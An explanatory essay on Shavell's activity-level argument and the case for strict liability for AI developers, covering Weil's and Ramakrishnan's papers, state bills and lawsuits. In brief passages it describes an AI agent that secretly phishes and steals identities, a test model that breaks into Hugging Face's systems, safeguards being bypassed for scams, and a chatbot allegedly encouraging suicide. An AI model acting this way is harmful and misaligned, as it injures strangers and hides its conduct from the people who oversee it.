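# Shavell's activity-level problem and strict liability for AI

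## Shavell's argument that negligence permits too much risky activity

Courts use two main rules, negligence and strict liability, to decide who pays after an accident. The activity-level problem, a result in the economics of accident law, is that negligence makes people careful but gives them no reason to limit how much of a dangerous activity they do. The economist Steven Shavell modeled this formally in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), using drivers, taxis and restaurants as examples. The law professor Gabriel Weil and others now rely on this result to argue that AI developers should pay for the harm their systems cause even when they took reasonable care.

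Tort law lets someone who suffers harm sue whoever caused it and collect compensation, called damages. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution that a court requires. For example, a driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg pays if they were speeding, but if they took due care, the pedestrian bears the loss. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the dominant rule. Strict liability mainly covers especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

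Courts determine due care by roughly weighing the cost of precautions against risk. A precaution is due if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the probability of an accident times the size of the loss, so a 3% chance of a $100,000 loss is an expected harm of $3,000.

Economists first compared strict liability and negligence by how much care each would produce, and found no difference. John Prather Brown proved this in 1973. A strictly liable injurer bears the costs of both precautions and accidents, so it picks the level of care that minimizes the total. An injurer under negligence meets the court's standard because doing so is cheaper than paying damages. If the court sets the standard correctly, both injurers take equal care. But these economists treated the amount of driving, blasting or manufacturing as fixed, and Shavell's contribution was to let it vary.

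Shavell's main example is a driver, whose care level is how carefully he drives and whose activity level is how much he drives. Even careful driving injures some pedestrians, and the expected harm that remains after due care is the residual risk. Under negligence, a driver who always takes due care never pays for any of this harm. He therefore considers only what a trip is worth to him, and will go out "on a mere whim" even though each extra mile adds to the expected harm to pedestrians. Under strict liability, he would have to pay for those injuries, so he would make only the trips worth more to him than the damages he would expect to pay.

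### The model

The injurer in Shavell's model chooses two things: x, the care it takes each time, and y, how much of the activity it does. Each unit of activity causes expected harm l(x), which falls as care rises, though each further bit of care helps less than the one before. The function a(x, y) is what the activity is worth to the injurer in money terms, after subtracting the cost and trouble of taking care. Social welfare is the injurer's benefit minus the harm to victims:

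W(x, y) = a(x, y) − y·l(x)

Under strict liability the injurer pays for all the harm, y·l(x), so it maximises a(x, y) − y·l(x), which is W. The levels of care and activity that are best for the injurer are therefore also best for society. A court only has to measure the harm after an accident, without working out what those levels are.

Under negligence, the injurer takes due care, x̄, and pays no damages, so it chooses its activity level y to maximise a(x̄, y) without counting the harm. It adds activity until one more unit would be worth nothing to it. Welfare is highest at a lower level of activity, where one more unit is worth l(x̄), the harm that the unit can be expected to cause. With no liability at all, the injurer also takes no care and maximises a(0, y). Shavell concludes in Proposition 1 that, for accidents between strangers in which only the injurer can affect the risk, strict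 liability is efficient, negligence is worse, and no liability is worse still.

The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. Everyone is risk-neutral, meaning that they treat a 10% chance of paying $100,000 like a certain bill for $10,000. The legal system costs nothing to run, courts measure care without error, and the distribution of wealth does not affect welfare. Injurers can pay what they owe, an assumption that Shavell (2002) spells out in his longer treatment, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. W has no term for benefits to outsiders, so the model covers only activities whose whole benefit goes to the injurer or, in the market version, to its customers. A strictly liable injurer no longer maximises W if it cannot pay what it owes or if its activity also helps people who pay nothing for it.

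### A worked example

Suppose an injurer can do up to five units of some activity. The first unit is worth 10 to the injurer, the second 8, then 6, 4 and 2. Without precautions, each unit causes expected harm of 7. Care that costs 1 per unit reduces this harm to 4, so it is well worth taking, and the full social cost of a unit is then 5.

| Rule | Care cost per unit | Expected harm per unit | Units done | Value of those units | Care plus harm | Welfare |
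|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 1 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Negligence | 1 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| No liability | 0 | 7 | 5 | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Negligence, stricter standard | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4 | 28 | 20.4 | 7.6 |

A strictly liable injurer bears the full cost of 5 per unit and stops after the third unit, because the fourth is worth only 4. Under negligence, the injurer takes the same care but bears a cost of only 1 per unit, so it does all five. The last two units are worth 6 together but cost society 10, so negligence leaves society 4 worse off than strict liability. Negligence is still far better than no liability, under which the activity costs society more than it is worth.

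In the bottom row, the court requires more care, which costs 2.5 per unit and cuts expected harm to 2.6. For each unit considered alone, this is a mistake, because the additional 1.5 of care prevents only 1.4 of harm. Yet welfare rises from 5 to 7.6. The fifth unit is worth only 2, less than the cost of the required care, so the injurer drops it. Society saves more from losing that unit than it wastes on extra care for the other four.

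Shavell shows that, under fairly weak conditions, the best due-care standard under negligence is higher than the efficient level of care, because it has to make up for the court's inability to control activity directly. A court that applied the ordinary cost-benefit test to each precaution would never set the standard that high.

In this example, this works only while compliance costs no more than 5 per unit. Above that, the injurer does better to ignore the standard, take the efficient care costing 1, and pay for the harm. The injurer is then in effect strictly liable, and Shavell sets that case aside as not really a negligence rule.

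How much this matters depends on the risk that remains after the injurer takes care. If care costing 1 had cut expected harm to 0.5, the social cost of a unit would be 1.5, all five units would be worth doing, and the two rules would give the same outcome. Shavell illustrates this with dogs. Walking a friendly dog poses little danger if the owner takes ordinary precautions, so a few too many walks do little damage. A dog of a vicious breed may stay dangerous on a leash, so it matters that negligence gives its owner no reason to exercise it in the yard or to keep a different dog.

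### When the injurer is a business

A firm's activity level is its output, which depends as much on customers as on the firm. The liability rule affects output through the price. Shavell supposes that the careful drivers are now taxi drivers in a competitive market. Under negligence they pay no damages, so fares cover only the cost of running a careful taxi. Because fares leave out the harm to pedestrians, passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected harm per ride, and demand falls to the right level. Strict liability is therefore again better than negligence, which is Shavell's Proposition 2.

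In a numerical example from Shavell's 2002 account, a product costs 10 to make, and care costing 2 cuts the expected harm to bystanders from 9 to 3 per unit. Five customers value the product at 40, 20, 17, 13 and 11. Under negligence the price is 12, and four of them buy. The sale to the customer who values the product at 13 is excessive, because each unit costs society 15 once the expected harm is included. Under strict liability the price is 15, and that customer does not buy.

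Now let the victims be the customers themselves. If they know the risk, the problem largely goes away. A buyer who sees a price of 12 and knows that the product carries an expected loss of 3, which nobody will make good, treats it as costing 15 and decides accordingly. The rules come apart again when buyers misjudge the risk. Diners who underestimate the chance of food poisoning eat out too often under negligence, and diners who overestimate it eat out too little. Under strict liability their beliefs are irrelevant, since the price already includes the expected loss and the restaurant will compensate them. (This works only for losses that money can make good. Someone who underestimates a risk of death will still take too much of it.)

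Whether liability is necessary also depends on what customers know. When they know each seller's risk, competition makes sellers careful, because a careless seller loses customers. When they know only the industry average, no single restaurant gains from a cleaner kitchen, so liability has to supply the incentive, and either strict liability or negligence will do so. Strict liability has the advantage only when customers misjudge even the average, which is Shavell's Proposition 3. The activity-level argument is therefore strongest for harm to strangers, who get nothing from the product and have no say in how much of it people buy.

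### Accidents that victims can also affect

The argument so far has left out victims' behaviour, which also affects the number of accidents. Pedestrians, for example, choose how carefully to cross the road and how much to walk. Strict liability then needs a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim who took less than due care. Without it, a pedestrian with guaranteed compensation would have no financial reason to look both ways.

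With that defence in place, each rule controls only one side's activity, so neither is efficient. Under negligence, careful drivers pay no damages and drive too much, while pedestrians bear their own losses and walk the right amount. Under strict liability with the defence, drivers drive the right amount, but careful pedestrians walk too much because they are sure of compensation. Shavell calls the choice one "between the lesser of two evils", and states in Proposition 4 that strict liability with the defence is better if lowering injurers' activity is sufficiently important.

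Proposition 5 shows that no liability rule that depends only on the harm and on the two sides' care can be efficient. Let s be the victim's care and t the victim's activity. An accident needs both parties, so expected harm is y·t·l(x, s), and doubling either the driving or the walking doubles it. Any such rule makes the injurer pay some amount q(x, s) and leaves the victim with the rest, l − q. Each side chooses the right amount of activity only if it bears all the harm, which requires q to equal l for the injurer and zero for the victim. No rule can meet both conditions, because whatever the injurer pays goes to the victim and reduces the victim's loss.

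Shavell notes that negligence combined with a tax on the injurer's activity would break that link and be efficient. Victims bear their own losses under negligence and so behave properly, and the tax makes careful injurers bear the cost they would otherwise escape. In the five-unit example, a tax of 4 per unit would raise the injurer's cost to 5 and stop it after three units, just as strict liability does. But someone has to know the residual risk in advance and measure how much activity takes place. Alternatively, Shavell suggests, injurers could pay the state for the harm they do while victims bear their own losses.

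Where liability is the only tool, the choice of rule depends on whose activity the law has more reason to restrain. Shavell thinks this helps to explain why strict liability survives in isolated areas, such as ultrahazardous activities and the keeping of wild animals. Injurers in these cases are doing something distinctive that poses a real risk, while the victims are mostly going about their ordinary lives, which the law has no reason to discourage.

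Shavell acknowledges that his theory does not explain why negligence dominates in the legal systems he considered. In his model, strict liability with the defence is better than negligence "at least as often as otherwise". For an explanation, he looks to risk sharing, ease of administration and the cost to society of a wider scope for lawsuits. His assumptions leave out all of these factors, so the model alone is not enough to determine which rule a legal system should adopt.

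### Why courts leave activity out

Shavell's argument depends on the due-care standard leaving out how much people engage in an activity. If courts treated too much driving as negligence, drivers would cut back to avoid liability, and most of the inefficiency would disappear. Some could remain because, as A. Mitchell Polinsky pointed out, too many firms could still enter a market even if each produced the right amount. Shavell argues that courts don't do this because they are in no position to judge the right amount. To decide how many miles a person ought to drive, a court would need to know what the trips were worth to that person. It would also need a record of past trips, whereas a judgment about care usually concerns only the moments before the accident. Judging a firm's output would be even harder, because the court would have to balance production costs against what consumers would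 pay. Shavell compares this to running a centrally planned economy.

This reason is weaker where the information is easy to get. Shavell expects courts to include activity in the standard when its proper level is obvious, and he gives an example from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Driving down a narrow, poorly maintained mountain road in snow may be negligent no matter how well one drives, unless one has a very good reason to take that road.

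The same reasoning applies to more than the number of miles driven. Shavell writes that the activity level is a problem only because the due-care standard omits it, and that injurers will mishandle any other variable the standard omits. His example is research into safety technology. If courts do not consider whether a firm did enough of this research, a firm under negligence will do too little. Advocates of strict liability now make the same point about safety research at AI companies.

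For this example, he refers the reader to Richard Posner, the legal scholar and later federal judge. Shavell says his whole article builds on the discussion in Posner's textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*, the clearest he knew of. *Strict Liability* (Posner, 1973) contains an earlier sketch of the distinction between care and activity.

Some omitted variables look like ordinary precautions. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under strict liability the firm might replace it, since it would pay for any accident. Under negligence it might keep the crane, expecting that an injured person would struggle to prove that a newer one was clearly needed. How often a driver checks the mirrors is also omitted, because courts cannot find out.

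Giuseppe Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, concludes that there is no natural line between care and activity level. His example is a man who can cycle home along a dangerous highway or take a longer, safer path. If he often chooses the highway, he is both doing too much of a risky activity and failing to take a precaution. His choice of route counts as care, which negligence can control, if a court would examine it in deciding whether he was negligent. Otherwise it counts as activity, and he will weigh the risk to others only if he has to pay for the harm.

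## The case for strict liability for AI developers

If activity means whatever choices the due-care standard leaves out, the activity-level argument about AI depends on a prediction about which of a developer's choices courts will examine after its system hurts somebody. Gabriel Weil thinks they will examine only a few. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) starts with an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It generally won't consider whether the trip was worth the danger to other road users, or whether a lighter car would have been enough.

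Weil expects courts to ask equally narrow questions in AI cases. A court would check whether the company used well-established safety practices and alignment techniques, which are methods for making a system behave as its developers intend. It would not consider whether the company should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knew about making it safe. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil imagined OpenAI releasing GPT-5 (then a future model) after all the standard testing. If someone got around the safeguards and used the model to run a massive internet scam, Weil thought OpenAI would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might not hold.

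Weil's newest paper on the subject, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (July 2026), takes this further, at least in the passages that the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Weil argues that some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In such cases there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". Weil thinks that the developer could have avoided the harm only by not releasing the model, and that negligence law cannot penalise the release if the developer was otherwise careful. Ramakrishnan argues instead that courts can treat the release itself as careless.

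In the extreme case of Shavell's model, no amount of care reduces the expected harm l(x), so due care is zero and all of the harm is residual risk. Negligence then gives the same result as no liability. Developers can reduce many of the risks from real AI systems, but the less their precautions achieve, the closer negligence comes to no liability.

Weil also argues that even when a developer did skip a precaution, the victim may struggle to prove that this caused the injury. Ramakrishnan attributes this argument to Weil's *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a law review article due out in 2027. Suppose a developer skipped a round of testing and its model later gave someone dangerous advice. Under negligence, the victim has to show that the testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have found the fault and held the model back. That is hard to show when nobody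 can trace how the model arrived at its advice. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed this burden in other fields. Where they don't, the developer can skip the testing without paying damages, just as Shavell's driver can neglect the mirrors.

### What activity means for AI

Miles are a fair measure of how much someone drives, but AI has no equivalent measure, because a developer decides whether to train a model, whether to release it and how soon to build the next one, while customers decide how much to use it. Weil treats training and deploying advanced systems together as the risky activity. Liability affects each decision differently, and only some of the effect comes through the price customers pay.

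Using AI is the activity closest to Shavell's taxi rides. Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, costs $2 a task to run, and that each task causes 50 cents of expected harm to people other than the user, even with due care. Under negligence, competition pushes the price down to $2, so a customer who values the task at $2.20 buys it, although it costs society $2.50. Under strict liability the price is $2.50, and that customer doesn't buy it. Weil describes this gap between price and social cost in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024): when a product endangers people who neither make it nor buy it, its price leaves out the risk. Strict liability corrects the problem less precisely when products are sold at a flat monthly fee, because a higher fee drives away some subscribers but those who stay still pay nothing extra for one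 more task.

Liability affects a developer's decision to release a model, even before it sets a price. The developer will withhold the model if it expects the revenue to fall short of the damages and running costs combined. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the files that make up the model, and anyone can run them. If it gives the files away, it can't reduce use by raising the price. Liability on the developer can then influence whether it releases the model, and in what form, but not how much people use it afterwards.

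A model can do harm before it has any customers. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into several other services. Keith Porcaro (2026) recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. Under strict liability, damages for accidents like this become part of the cost of developing a model. That cost does not rise with the number of later customers, so it affects prices only indirectly, by making some projects too expensive to start.

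Strict liability could lead a developer to delay a release when negligence would not. Weil wants a developer to wait, say, six months for better tools for understanding what happens inside a model if it sees even a one-in-a-million chance that releasing the model would cause human extinction. For a less extreme risk, suppose that releasing a model now would bring in $500 million over the next six months but cause $800 million in expected harm to strangers. If the developer waits for better tools, expected harm falls to $200 million. A strictly liable developer waits, because it gives up $500 million in revenue to save $600 million in expected damages. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the court's standard would not reduce its damages by waiting, so it releases now.

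Liability would affect timing more than Weil suggests when he tells readers worried about innovation that it would slow AI only when expected damages begin to rival the benefits. The developer in the example would wait even if the model were going to earn $10 billion over its lifetime, because the decision depends on how much harm the delay prevents and how much the delay costs. A rival's imminent launch would raise that cost, and Weil acknowledges that races between companies can distort their decisions.

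Shavell's other remedy, negligence combined with a tax on the activity, looks less promising here. Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, points out that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A tax on size would therefore charge careful and careless developers alike. Liability would charge each developer for the harm its own system did. Weil calls this a "misalignment tax" and hopes it will exceed the cost of making systems safe.

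Strict liability also works without prior agreement on how dangerous AI is. Regulators have to settle that question at least roughly before they write rules, whereas a court can wait and measure the harm. But the developer still has to estimate the risk in advance, and if it underestimates a danger tenfold, it will release too much too soon under either rule. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Weil on this point, Weil replied that developers should have to buy insurance, so that a more cautious insurer would also assess the risk.

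### Why harm to strangers matters most

Weil's case is strongest for people who have no dealings with the AI company or its customers. Users who suffer harm can switch to a competitor, demand compensation or stop using AI. Weil notes that users may not notice the harm or may find it hard to switch, but these pressures still give companies some reason to invest in safety. Someone whose identity an AI agent steals has no such leverage and bears the loss, while the developer and the user share the agent's benefits.

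Victims' activity also supports Weil's argument for strict liability. In Shavell's example of taxi drivers and pedestrians, the pedestrians walk too much when they are sure of compensation. But a person who loses their savings in an AI-run scam was doing nothing riskier than keeping a bank account, and few people would keep more money in the bank because an AI company might one day have to compensate them.

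Shavell's argument for strict liability applies less well when the victims are companies that run important computer systems, because they can do a good deal to protect themselves. They would need an incentive to fix known security flaws, which the contributory-negligence defence provides in Shavell's model.

Many of the first lawsuits over AI models concern harm to users. Ramakrishnan describes the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. His family's lawyers allege that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him. When the victims are customers, the activity-level argument favors strict liability over negligence only if they misjudge the danger, as Shavell's diners misjudge the risk of food poisoning. That may well be true of a teenager confiding in a chatbot, but it needs evidence. When the victims are strangers, customers' beliefs about the risk make no difference, because customers do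 not bear it.

### Safety methods that do not exist yet

Weil argues that Shavell's point about neglected safety research matters especially for AI because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. A victim can much more easily accuse a developer of ignoring an established safety method than of failing to invent one.

Suppose a research programme costs $50 million and has a 30% chance of producing a method that would cut the expected harm from a company's models by $300 million. A strictly liable company would fund the research, because the expected saving in damages is $90 million. Under negligence, a company that follows established practice owes no damages, so the research saves it nothing. Success could even cost the company money, because courts may make the new method part of due care, and the company would then have to pay to use it.

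In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that only strict liability rewards this kind of research. Weil says that Ramakrishnan and two co-authors acknowledged this in an earlier article. Weil also argues that regulators' rules, like negligence, can make companies adopt known practices but do little to make them look for new ones.

In 2024, the AI company Anthropic wrote to California lawmakers about a proposed AI safety law. It suggested that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and this materially contributed to the catastrophe. The letter also acknowledged that best practices in AI safety were still a subject of original research. Weil replied that following them therefore doesn't ensure safety. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon even with the best available safeguards,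 the responsible choice may be to hold it back until the safeguards improve. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer that released the model with those safeguards would not have to pay for the resulting harm.

Even under strict liability, companies would do too little safety research, because each counts only the damages it would avoid paying itself. If a new method would prevent $300 million of expected harm at the company that developed it and the same amount at each of three rivals, society would gain four times as much as the company. Weil accepts that safety research is a public good, something that benefits many people who do not pay for it, and proposes prizes and government funding to make up the shortfall.

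### The legal route and the common-usage test

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. This liability covers foreseeable harm from the activity's inherent danger. Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous too. A judge would decide this, because it is a question of law.

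Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies for strict liability only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care, and it is not in common usage. The older *Restatement (Second)*, which Shavell drew on, treated common usage as only one of six factors for a court to weigh, so a common activity could still qualify.

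Weil addressed both conditions in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the January 2024 draft of the article now called *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Weil thought frontier AI clearly passed the common-usage test because training the most advanced models takes enormous computing power. The risk condition was more controversial. Weil believed the evidence supported it, but conceded that putting any software project in this category would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation" and that courts applying existing law mechanically would probably not do so.

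Another difficulty, according to Ramakrishnan, is that courts have generally applied this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. For example, they treat the improper use of a gun as the danger, not its sale. An AI developer whose customer misuses a model looks more like a seller. Porcaro adds that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, whereas an AI system that breaks into computers may cause only financial loss or data theft.

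AI could also fail the common-usage test as it spreads. Ramakrishnan expects many more developers, including some outside the United States, to become able to build models with dangerous capabilities, so developing such models would no longer be rare. A court could reach the same result sooner by treating the use of AI, which is already widespread, as the relevant activity.

Shavell argued in his 2018 article that the common-usage test is a mistake. The test leaves common activities to negligence, including hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas. But limiting a dangerous activity is no less useful when many people do it, and a common activity can cause more total harm than a rare one even if each instance is less dangerous. Total harm is only a rough guide to how much society loses by relying on negligence, because many of these activities have benefits that exceed their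 risks, but the test does not measure that loss either. Applied to AI, the test would make strict liability harder to obtain as more companies built dangerous models, which is when total harm would probably be growing.

### Proposals for new laws

A legislature can avoid these doctrinal problems by imposing liability directly. The current proposals would do so for different parts of the activity.

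| Proposal | Who would pay | For what | Activity mainly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island SB 358 | The developer, if the user and any company that modified the model are blameless | Conduct by an AI system that would be a tort if a human did it | Release and use |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic harm | Training and release |
| Porcaro's proposal | The company hosting the model and the user | Harm from testing or using a model | Testing and use |

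Weil helped to design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. In the bill's typical case, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this. The user could not reasonably have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would still be liable. Because some torts depend on a person's state of mind, courts would presume that an AI system had the state of mind they would infer from similar conduct by a human, unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

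The bill's rule is narrower than strict liability in Shavell's model because the developer pays only when its system behaves in a way that would be wrongful for a person. If an AI system drives a car as well as a careful human and still hits a pedestrian, the developer would not have to pay, because a careful human would have committed no tort. The bill would therefore leave Shavell's original problem of too much careful driving unsolved.

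The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for any state to adopt. The bill would classify the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model as abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to apply the common-usage test. Strict liability would begin at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill does not address victims' own carelessness, so courts would have to decide whether a power company that had ignored known security flaws could recover full damages.

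Deaths and injuries count towards these thresholds if they occur in a single event or build up over twelve months across one developer's models, so liability can depend on how much the models are used. Suppose a model causes one death a year for every ten million users. With 900 million users it would cause 90 deaths, and the developer would owe nothing under the bill. With 1.2 billion users it would cause 120, and the developer would have to pay for them all. Below the threshold, therefore, the price of the model would still leave out much of the harm.

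The bill covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations. The institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes this as a threshold for models, but the bill applies it to developers. A company that has passed it once is covered for all its frontier models, including those that took less computing to train, while a company that has never passed it is exempt, however dangerous its models are.

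Porcaro would put liability on the companies that host models and the people who use them, whereas the model bill exempts both. This may fit existing law better, since someone who runs a dangerous model resembles the user of dynamite more than its seller. The choice matters most for open-weight models. Under the model bill, a developer would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes during the five years after it released the weights, which gives it a reason not to release a dangerous model. But once the model is released, hosts and users can run it as much as they like without facing strict liability for the harm. Porcaro's rule would make them liable, but not a developer that gave its model away and did not host it.

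## Whether negligence law can reach the decision to release a model

There would be less need for such laws if negligence law already made developers pay for releasing models that were too dangerous. Ramakrishnan thinks it does. Weil thinks a court can't find a developer negligent unless it can name a precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent.

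Suppose a developer knows that its new AI agent may steal from strangers, has found no way to reduce the risk, and launches the agent anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks one could describe this as releasing too many models, which is a question of activity level, or as releasing models carelessly, which he finds more natural. He adds that the label matters little, because courts can find it negligent to do something at all when there is no reasonably safe way to do it.

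### How courts decide what to examine

Gilles (1992), in *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels*, argued that American courts control activity levels considerably more than scholars had recognized. As Dari Mattiacci summarizes it, a court that cannot work out whether one person's conduct was worth the risk can still make a general rule about when, where and how much people may do such things. A rule saves the court from investigating every case, so courts rely on rules more as information gets harder to obtain. For AI, a court might rule that nobody may publish the weights of a model that can design a dangerous virus, without weighing each model's benefits.

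Dari Mattiacci argues that courts should ignore precautions that are expensive to verify and do little to reduce harm. The precautions they still examine can include decisions about whether to act at all. In an American case from 1871, a train killed a man who had gone onto the tracks to save a child, and the jury found that he had not been careless. If he had gone to save a kitten, the jury would presumably have found him careless.

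By this standard, courts have good reason to examine releases. A launch happens on a known date, usually leaves internal documents, and exposes the public to most of a model's risks. The number of tasks customers run afterwards is more like a typical activity level, such as the number of miles a person drives. Shavell thought courts could not judge activity levels, but Ramakrishnan points out that courts regularly judge whether a product is too dangerous to sell, even when the science is difficult.

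### Cases about whether to act at all

Ramakrishnan's main example is *Lance v. Wyeth*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 2014. Catherine Lance took the diet pill Redux for several months in 1997 and died in 2004 of high blood pressure in the lungs, which her mother blamed on the drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Redux, and the packaging carried a prominent warning about this disease. Her mother argued that Wyeth should never have sold the drug, not that the warning was inadequate.

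Wyeth replied that Pennsylvania law allowed claims against drug makers only for impurities and inadequate warnings, and that judges and juries lacked the knowledge to decide what a drug was worth. The court let the mother's claim proceed, agreeing with her that a manufacturer's duty of care can require it to give a warning, give a stronger one, or not sell the drug at all. Her case is close to the situation Weil describes, because she did not have to propose a safer version of Redux.

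The decision supports claims against AI developers less than it first appears to. The court ruled before trial, so it assumed that the mother's allegations were true, including that Wyeth knew or should have known that the drug's risks exceeded its benefits for every class of patient. Two justices dissented. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Recent Developments in Product Liability Litigation* (2014) describes the ruling as more limited than some of its language suggests. A drug that nobody should take is an easy case, but an AI model that helps criminals run scams may also help millions of people with their work. A plaintiff would have to show that the developer should have kept the model off the market despite those benefits.

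A developer might compare its model to the rabies vaccine, which the *Restatement (Second)* gives as an example of an unavoidably unsafe product. The vaccine can do serious damage, but rabies is so deadly that selling the vaccine is justified, and the seller is not strictly liable. The Pennsylvania court said this passage did not protect Wyeth, partly because it covers only products that appear to do some good. A useful AI model would meet that condition, but the passage concerns strict liability, and the court doubted that it carried over to negligence. The comparison is also weak for harm to strangers, because the patient who bears the vaccine's risks also gets its benefits.

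Negligence in releasing an AI model would also be harder to prove. The mother's lawyers said their most critical evidence was the FDA's eventual conclusion that Redux was unsuitable for any patient, and no American agency makes such findings about AI models.

Ramakrishnan also cites the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951). A batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground and injured Bessie Stone, who was standing outside her house almost 100 yards away. Players had hit a ball into the road only about six times in 38 years, and the House of Lords decided that the club had not been negligent. Lord Reid added that if nobody could play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

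According to the study guide Casebriefs, the test in *Bolton* considers how likely and how serious an injury is, but not how hard it would be to prevent. Under that test, proving that no precaution could have worked would not help a developer. But Lord Reid's remark did not decide the case, since the club won, and American courts usually do consider the cost of precautions. The American authority that Ramakrishnan quotes instead treats conduct as negligent if its risk outweighs the social value of the conduct or of the way the defendant carried it out.

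### Social norms and the first lawsuits

Ramakrishnan agrees with Weil that few judges would let a jury blame a truck driver for taking a longer, prettier route to the grocery store. He thinks this is because social norms permit ordinary driving, including trips that are hard to justify. He sees no similar norm that would excuse a company for releasing a dangerous AI system because nobody could predict or prevent what it might do.

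He also doubts that jurors would care about the distinction between care and activity. Under California's standard instructions, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A developer that defended a release by saying it had no way to make the model safer might even have to pay punitive damages, which courts can award for reckless indifference to others.

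This is a prediction about attitudes, which can change. If companies routinely release models with known flaws and most people find the models useful, judges may come to treat the decision to release one like the decision to drive to the store, which courts generally don't review for negligence.

Ramakrishnan's other evidence comes from the defenses that AI companies have used. In every case he found, the developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over Adam Raine's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. They also say its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it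 had tested the model thoroughly, that the model had passed, and that it had taken reasonable steps before and after the release.

These pleadings do less to answer Weil than Ramakrishnan suggests. A company that can point to its testing has no reason to tell a jury that its product was uncontrollable. OpenAI's defense is also the one Weil expects careful developers to win with. If a jury finds the testing reasonable, the company will owe nothing for negligence, whatever risk remained. The family's allegations about the launch are also about testing, which they say OpenAI cut short, so a court could decide the case without considering whether it is negligent to release a model that has been through every available test and is still dangerous.

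Another suit concerns a victim who was not the user. The plaintiff says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. This argument relies on the unpredictability of the user rather than the model. But if a court finds that a developer owed the victim no duty of care, the case ends without a jury considering whether the developer was careless.

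### Treating a malfunction as evidence of negligence

A plaintiff in a negligence case normally needs evidence that the defendant took less than due care, or the judge will end the case before it reaches a jury. Such evidence is hard to get against an AI company because most of the experts work in the industry. Many outside experts used to work there and may still own shares in their former employers, or they rely on the companies for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which egregious behavior by a model would be enough evidence of negligence for a jury to hear the case.

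Courts already let juries infer negligence from some accidents alone, such as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. Many states have a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that when a model encourages a user to commit suicide, the developer probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

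He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. A model malfunctions under the first if it does something that would be seriously unlawful for a human, such as a crime or an intentional tort, and under the second if it violates a clear expectation of safety held by its users or by third parties. The first definition is close to the test in Rhode Island's bill, but the bill would not let a developer escape liability by showing that it had been careful.

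In a milder version of the doctrine, the jury may find the developer negligent without further evidence but does not have to. In a stronger version, the jury must find negligence unless the developer proves that it probably took reasonable care.

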